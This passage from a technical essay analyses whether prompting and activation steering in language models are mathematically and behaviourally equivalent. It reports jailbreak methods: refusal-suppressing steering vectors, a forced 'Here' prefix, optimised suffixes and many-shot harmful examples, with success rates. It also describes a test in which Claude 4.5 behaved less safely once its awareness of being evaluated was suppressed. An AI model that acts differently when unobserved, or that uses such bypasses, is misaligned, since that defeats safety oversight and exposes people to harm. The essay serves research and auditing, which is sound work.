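| Task | With instruction | Patched, no instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply three digits (accuracy) | 100% | 100% |
| Rewrite toxic comments (toxicity, lower is better) | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| Rewrite toxic comments (similarity to a reference) | 68.1 | 62.2 |
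| Translate French words (similarity) | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Translate Spanish words (similarity) | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| Name a country's capital (accuracy) | 79.0% | 47.6% |

The patches carry a lot of information about the instruction. The input "3, 4, 7" doesn't indicate that the numbers should be multiplied, but the patched model multiplied them after ten examples. But the arithmetic scores are the best of ten training steps, each tested on only 20 problems, so the true accuracy could be somewhat below 100%.

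The other results are weaker than they look. The patched model's rewritten comments were slightly less toxic than the prompted model's, but they were also less similar to the reference rewrites, so they may have lost some of the original meaning. The translation scores measure similarity of meaning according to another language model, so a wrong but related word can score well. On naming capitals, where each question has a single right answer, the patched model lost about two fifths of its accuracy.

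In the most informative experiment, Mazzawi and colleagues put new facts into the weights. The prompt defined a dictionary of made-up keys and values, and the model had to look up a key. They tested the patch on questions worded like those used in calibration, such as what a dictionary entry "equals", and on reworded ones, such as what is "stored" under the key.

| Dictionary entries | Same wording | New wording |
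|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 83.3% |
| 8 | 99% | 79.1% |
| 16 | 98% | 53.0% |
| 32 | 91% | 42.7% |

With the dictionary in its prompt, the model answered every question in the original wording correctly. Mazzawi and colleagues don't report its accuracy on the new wording, but rewording such simple questions should make little difference.

They attribute the drop to overfitting and expect better regularisation to help. Perhaps, though, no fixed patch of this kind can handle both wordings, because the same key needs different shifts in different questions. Fitting a patch to several wordings and testing it on another would help distinguish these explanations. If accuracy stayed low even on the wordings used for fitting, the cause would be the form of the patch.

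### What an average of activations approximates

Many steering vectors are averages of differences between hidden states. Mazzawi and colleagues say their derivation justifies this practice, because the thought vector is also an average and minimises the squared error. For any constant vector $s$,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i}\lVert\delta_i - s\rVert^2 = \lVert\bar\delta - s\rVert^2 + \frac1n\sum_{i}\lVert\delta_i - \bar\delta\rVert^2.$$

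Choosing $s = \bar\delta$ makes the first term on the right zero. The other term is the spread of the shifts around their average, which no constant vector can reduce. The average is therefore the best constant approximation by this measure, but it may not be a good one. The average of any set of vectors has this property, so the result can't explain why steering works when it does.

The derivation also applies only when the averaged differences come from the same tokens with and without the prompt, at the place where the vector will be added. If a researcher instead compares two opposite instructions, each followed by the same text, the average difference at the first layer equals the thought vector for one instruction minus that for the other. Adding this difference approximates the effect of swapping one instruction for the other, which may differ from the effect of adding either one.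 The "Love" and "Hate" vectors of Turner and colleagues don't fit the derivation because they come from the tokens of the prompts themselves, not from the text that follows.

### Fixed updates trained on the model's output

A fixed update can also target the model's output instead of its hidden states. *Prompt Baking* (2024) trains new weights so that the model without the prompt assigns nearly the same probabilities to texts as the original model did with it. The training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two probability distributions differ, and often took as little as five minutes. Baking in prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning improved scores on several mathematics, coding and science benchmarks when the model was given no examples.

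The non-existence examples don't rule this out. They concern exact matches inside one block, whereas a trained update can use every layer and only has to produce similar output probabilities. However, it requires a training run for each prompt, which the closed-form patches avoid.

*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* also fits one weight change to each prompt by ridge regression, but keeps the prompt's keys and values in place while the model answers. Because the change supplements the prompt, the results give little evidence about whether a patch could replace the prompt.

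### Large models and long prompts

Closed-form thought patches have not been tested on large models. Mazzawi and colleagues used a model with 1 billion weights. Goldwaser and colleagues tested models with up to 7 billion, but they computed new patches for every token and did not study whether a patch could be reused.

The prompts and answers were also short. Apart from the dictionaries, each prompt was an instruction of at most a few sentences, and the answers were numbers, single words or one rewritten comment. With such short texts, the amount of other text sharing attention with the prompt hardly varies. In a long conversation, the prompt's share of attention would change while the patch stayed the same. Long prompts also often contain rules that apply only in some situations, and a patch would have to reproduce each rule's effect only in those situations.

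Mazzawi and colleagues didn't report how their patches affect unrelated requests. A model patched to multiply numbers might also multiply them when a user asks it to sort them.

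## Which conclusions about steering the identities support

People draw the five conclusions below from the identities. The first is true by definition, but each of the other four needs a premise that the identities don't supply.

### "Prompting is steering"

Heyman and Vandeputte describe in-context learning as activation steering that the model itself carries out. They argue that a prompted hidden state always equals the unprompted one plus a vector, the difference between the two, and that adding a vector is steering.

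The identities support the conclusion that prompting is a form of steering only if steering can add a different vector at every token and layer, chosen after running the prompt. That definition also covers cases few people would call steering. If two unrelated models have the same number of layers and hidden states of the same length, the second model's hidden states equal the first model's plus a difference, so swapping one model for the other would also count as steering.

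Heyman and Vandeputte's use of the equation supports this reading. They use it to measure prompts and steering vectors on the same scale, token by token, and don't present it as a discovery. They also point out that an instruction placed before a question changes the hidden states of the question's tokens, so a full comparison has to include those tokens as well as the response.

### "So some steering vector does what this prompt does"

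For each token, some vector reproduces the prompt's effect, but this doesn't imply that a single vector works for all tokens. That would require the prompt to cause the same shift at every token, and the measured shifts of real prompts differ between tokens.

A researcher can check how far a given prompt is from uniform before trying to replace it. With $\delta_i$ for the shift at token $i$ and $\bar\delta$ for the average over $n$ tokens, the share of the total squared shift that the best constant vector accounts for is

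$$\frac{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}{\frac1n\sum_i\lVert\delta_i\rVert^2}.$$

For the two queries in the toy example, this fraction is $1.25/1.5625$, or 80%. In the linear-attention version it is zero, because the two shifts cancel. Even at 80%, the average vector can fail on an individual query. In the toy example, it brings $q'$ no closer to its prompted output than doing nothing.

The best evidence for this conclusion is behavioral. Constant vectors at every layer produced persona traits about as well as prompts did, and token-specific steering produced hidden states closer to a prompt's than a reworded prompt did. This is good evidence that, for broad traits, some intervention of fixed form does roughly what a prompt does. But for checkable instructions about format, a constant vector at one layer did almost nothing in most models. The identity holds equally well in both cases, so it can't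 explain the difference in results.

### "So every steering vector corresponds to a prompt"

The converse fails at a single head because a softmax head outputs an average of values, and an average stays inside the values' *convex hull*, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all. For two values, the hull is the straight line between them. Richter and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage*, call this an output cage and prove, for example, that no such average can compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. *Capacity-Controlled Global Attention for Graph Transformers* (2026) adds that the output cannot be longer than the longest value, and that a head cannot easily output zero, although opposite values can cancel.

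The same reasoning limits the shift. In $\lambda(\Delta h - h)$, the first term in brackets is an average of prompt values and the second is an average of context values. Their difference is therefore an average of differences between one prompt value and one context value, which gives

$$\lVert \lambda(\Delta h - h)\rVert \;\le\; \lambda \max_{p \in P,\; c \in C}\lVert v_p - v_c\rVert.$$

In the toy example, the two values are $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$ apart, so the prompt can't shift the output for any query by more than that. A steering vector has no such limit. Adding $(-3, 6)$ moves the output from $(1,0)$ to $(-2,6)$, far outside the segment between $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$.

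A different prompt could have longer values, but in most current models no prompt can make a later token's hidden state longer than some fixed length $R$. These models are pre-norm, meaning that they normalise the vectors that enter attention and the MLP, so their fixed weights can produce only outputs up to a certain length. The hidden state is the token's starting vector plus a fixed number of these outputs. Adding $\alpha v$ with $\alpha > 2R/\lVert v\rVert$ makes every such state longer than $R$, so no prompt can produce the result. This holds even for soft prompts, whose input vectors an optimiser can set freely. It doesn't hold for a prefix trained at every layer, because the optimiser can then make the values arbitrarily long.

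At extreme strengths, the added vector outweighs everything else in the running total. Normalisation then leaves nearly the same vector for every token, so the model predicts nearly the same next word whatever the text. But $R$ is a worst-case limit and probably much larger than the vectors people normally use, so this argument doesn't establish what happens at moderate strengths.

### Can a prompt reach a moderately steered state?

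Mishra and colleagues prove that, almost surely, no prompt made of words exactly reproduces a steered state. Only countably many texts exist, and each produces one point per token in a continuous space, so a random vector added to one point lands on another with probability zero. Vectors made from averages of hidden states need a longer proof, because they depend on the same weights as the points. For these vectors, Mishra and colleagues show that the steered and prompted states differ for some choice of weights. The functions involved are smooth enough that the states must then differ for almost all choices.

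Like their theorem about the next position, this one covers only exact equality. Even a steering vector a billionth of the usual length would move the hidden state off the set of points that prompts can reach, yet the model would almost always write the same answer. The theorem therefore doesn't support the stronger claim in one of the paper's figure captions, that no real prompt exhibits steered *behavior*. Mishra and colleagues leave it to later work to determine how close a prompt could come.

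The experiments used one vector that suppresses refusals and one for an "evil" persona, each with ten test prompts, on three models with at most about 1 billion weights. The SipIt algorithm recovers a text from its hidden states by trying every vocabulary entry at each position in turn. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered states but failed at the first token on steered states. Taking the nearest token at each position instead usually gave back the original prompt, and the model answered it as if unsteered.

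The failure at the first token is unsurprising because nothing precedes that token. Its hidden state can take only as many values as the vocabulary has entries, and adding almost any vector produces a state that matches none of them. SipIt also searches only for texts of the same length, so it can't find a prompt that works by putting an instruction in front.

Mishra and colleagues therefore also tried longer prompts, with up to 64 examples of a model complying with harmful requests. In Llama-3.2-1B, 32 or more examples often overcame refusals, but the hidden states moved further from the steered ones with more examples. The researchers infer that prompting and steering work by different means. This is possible, but the distance they measured includes all the effects of the examples, including those of their topics. It could grow even if the part of the hidden state that controls refusal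 moved towards its steered value.

In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, Akar (2026) searched directly for prompts that match steering vectors. The method adds a steering vector at the fixed template tokens between the user's text and the model's answer and records those tokens' hidden states at four layers. It then removes the vector and looks for a suffix to the user's text that produces similar hidden states at the same tokens. Starting from an initial suffix, the search uses gradients to propose token replacements and keeps the candidate whose hidden states have the smallest squared difference from the recorded ones.

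For a vector that makes a model answer in German, the suffixes reproduced the behavior almost perfectly and transferred well to other prompts and models. For a vector that suppresses refusals, the suffixes mostly stopped the model from using refusal phrases, but a stricter classifier counted only some of the answers as harmful compliance. The German result is less surprising, since a prompt can simply ask for German. The models were also small, with roughly 2 to 4 billion weights. Still, the thesis is good evidence that text can sometimes produce a behavior found by steering.

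Short prompts can often determine which token a model ranks as most likely to come next. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) placed optimised prompts of up to ten tokens before passages from Wikipedia. In Falcon and Llama models with 7 to 40 billion weights, they could make the true next token the model's top choice at least 97% of the time. For tokens among the 75 that the model already ranked most likely, they succeeded at least 85% of the time. Prompts of four tokens or fewer sometimes made one of the least likely tokens the top choice. The paper also proves an upper limit on what self-attention can output, based on how far its weight matrices can stretch a vector. This limit is compatible with the experimental results because very different hidden states can have the same most likely next token.

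The converse is therefore false for hidden states, and for behavior it depends on the vector. Its defenders can reasonably reply that they meant only behavior, but they then need separate evidence for each vector. Finding one suffix that works proves that a prompt exists for that vector, whereas a failed search may only mean that the search method was too weak.

### "So they share a mechanism"

Dherin and colleagues infer from the form of their patches that steering vectors and rank-one edits are aspects of "a single phenomenon". They also suggest that both techniques act on the same mechanism the model uses to adapt to its context.

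The argument relies on the premise that changes with the same algebraic form involve the same mechanism. But the theorem gives a patch of that form for any change to an attention output, including random noise, so under this premise adding noise would involve the same mechanism too.

Causal experiments give better evidence for a shared mechanism. Hendel and colleagues extracted a vector from a model that had read examples of a task. When they added it to the hidden states of a run without examples, the model produced similar outputs. Todd and colleagues traced such vectors to the outputs of specific attention heads and found that the vectors triggered the task in unfamiliar contexts too. These experiments show that a compact vector can carry a prompt's effect to the rest of the model. This evidence doesn't depend on the token-patch derivation, but it covers only the vectors and tasks tested.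 A vector built some other way may work through different components.

A researcher could disable parts of a model to test whether a prompt and a steering vector affect its output through the same route. If both lose their effect when the same few attention heads are disabled, and both keep it when other heads are disabled, they probably share a route. If disabling some heads stops only the prompt from working, at least part of the route differs.

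Similar effects are weak evidence that two steering vectors point in the same direction, let alone that they are equal. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares steering vectors built from the same data but with seven different types of prompt. On average, the vectors from all seven types shifted the models towards the target behavior, and no type was consistently best. But the cosine similarities between the vectors ranged from 0.07, almost a right angle, to 0.86.

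Other accounts unify prompting and steering without claiming that they work through the same internal process. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* treats steering as a change to a model's prior beliefs, and treats in-context examples as evidence that updates those beliefs. A theory that predicts behavior from beliefs doesn't require identical hidden states, so Mishra and colleagues' objection that these states differ doesn't rule it out.

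### "So they have the same side effects, robustness and generalisation"

If a fixed replacement matches the prompt exactly for every token at every layer, the prompted model and the modified model give the same probabilities at every step, so they also make the same mistakes and fail under the same attacks. A stored prefix meets this condition, and so do the added matrices in a model with linear attention, but a match at one layer and one token does not.

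Small differences matter because each token a model generates becomes part of its input. Suppose a prompted and a steered model have a 1% chance of producing different next tokens at each step, independent of the other steps. The chance that they generate the same 200 tokens is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. After the first different token, they are continuing different texts, and a match computed for the old text no longer applies. Their answers may still be equally good, but the identity is no reason to expect that.

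Robustness can differ sharply between the two routes. Mishra and colleagues compared steering with an attack that uses text alone, which forces the model to begin its answer with the word "Here". They tested both on 572 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no common refusal phrase:

| Model | No attack | Answer begins with "Here" | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
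| Gemma-3-1B | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.1% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

The scores probably overstate how often the models gave real help, since a vague or useless answer also counts as a success, but the last two rows still show a large change. On the ordinary Llama-3-8B, the text attack and steering had almost the same success rate. After a kind of safety training that exposes the model to disturbed hidden states, the text attack never worked and steering nearly always did. The similar results on the ordinary model therefore didn't mean that the two attacks would have the same weaknesses on the trained one.

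Steering vectors also generalise unevenly. In the comparison of seven prompt types, 29% to 43% of test cases moved in the opposite direction from the one intended, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% on individual datasets. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites a similar finding by Tan and colleagues. Prompts fail on some inputs too, but there is no reason to expect them to fail on the same ones. In Bao and colleagues' experiments with contrary requests, for example, users could easily override a written instruction but not steered tokens.

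The best opposing argument is that if steered hidden states stay near the prompted ones at every layer, the next-token probabilities should usually be near too, and many side effects would carry over. This is plausible for short answers with token-specific steering at all layers. But adding a single vector at one layer moved the hidden states there further from the prompted ones.

### What the identities do support

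Subtraction is a sound way to measure what a prompt contributes at a given place. Dherin and colleagues compare the shift to a counterfactual intervention. The shift isolates the causal effect of including the prompt, although the model never computes it in a single run. The comparison must keep the rest of the text the same, and the result depends on what else is in the context. If the toy prompt contains its token twice, the gate for $q$ is $6/7$. Deleting either copy lowers the gate by only about 0.11, to $3/4$, but deleting both lowers it to 0. An instruction repeated in a long system prompt can therefore seem unimportant when a researcher deletes one copy at a time.

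These measurements can also guide steering. Heyman and Vandeputte's comparison with earlier trial-and-error results suggests that the layers where a prompt acts strongly are good candidates for an intervention. The typical length of the shift gives a starting value for the strength, which is better than searching a range spanning several powers of ten. According to Heyman and Vandeputte, steering with the fitted vectors at one layer helps show how the model represents a trait at that point, while steering at all layers gives more information about how the model builds up that representation.

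In models with plain linear attention, adding one matrix per head replaces a prompt exactly and needs no calibration data.

The identities also give error bounds. By the convex-hull bound, for example, removing the toy prompt would change the head's output by at most 0.022 for a query with a gate of 1%. Zhu and Zhu's bound on the error from imitating a prompt token by steering depends on the query's distance from their matching set. Both bounds assume fixed inputs to one layer. They become very loose over a whole network because later layers can amplify an error. If each of 32 layers could double it, the error could grow by a factor of more than four billion.

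### Steering results as evidence in an audit

Safety auditors sometimes steer a model to see whether it can behave badly, then have to decide what the result implies about ordinary use. If outsiders can download the weights, they can steer the model too, so the result describes a real attack. If users can only send text, the result shows how the model behaves under an intervention they cannot perform. Mishra and colleagues recommend reporting success by prompting and by steering separately, which seems right given how much the two differed for the adversarially trained Llama.

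There is a good case for auditing models with steering even when users can interact with them only through text. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of all prompts, so if they find no harmful behavior, they may just have missed the prompt that produces it. Mishra and colleagues cite Casper and colleagues, who argue that access to text alone is insufficient for a rigorous audit, and Che and colleagues, who found that tampering with activations and weights exposes failures more reliably. On this view, if steering produces harmful behavior, a prompt that auditors haven't tried may produce it too.

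An auditor could follow up such a warning with Akar's method, by taking the steered hidden states as a target, searching for text that produces similar ones, and testing that text on the unmodified model. If the text works, the auditor has direct evidence of a weakness to prompts, but a failure leaves the question open. The result also depends on the classifier used to judge success. When Akar re-scored an earlier paper's outputs with a different classifier, the success rates were much lower than that paper had reported.

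A model may still be unsafe if a steering test finds no harmful behavior. The steering vector may be poor or may shift the model's behavior the wrong way on some inputs, and a prompt could produce the harmful behavior in another way.

Steering results are hardest to interpret when steering stands in for a situation that is difficult to create with text. Mishra and colleagues describe an Anthropic test in which Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses in standard safety tests. When the testers used steering to suppress the model's awareness that it was being evaluated, unsafe behavior increased, reaching 8% in one trial. This could be how the model behaves when it believes nobody is testing it. It could also be partly a product of unusual hidden states, especially since other work suggests that even vectors that are not carefully optimised can weaken a model's safety training.

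Auditors can partly separate these explanations by adding random vectors of the same length and checking whether unsafe behavior rises by a similar amount. They can also write scenarios realistic enough that the unsteered model doesn't recognize them as tests, and check whether it behaves as it did under steering. If the random vectors have little effect and the realistic scenarios produce similar failures, the 8% is much better evidence of how the model would behave in use.
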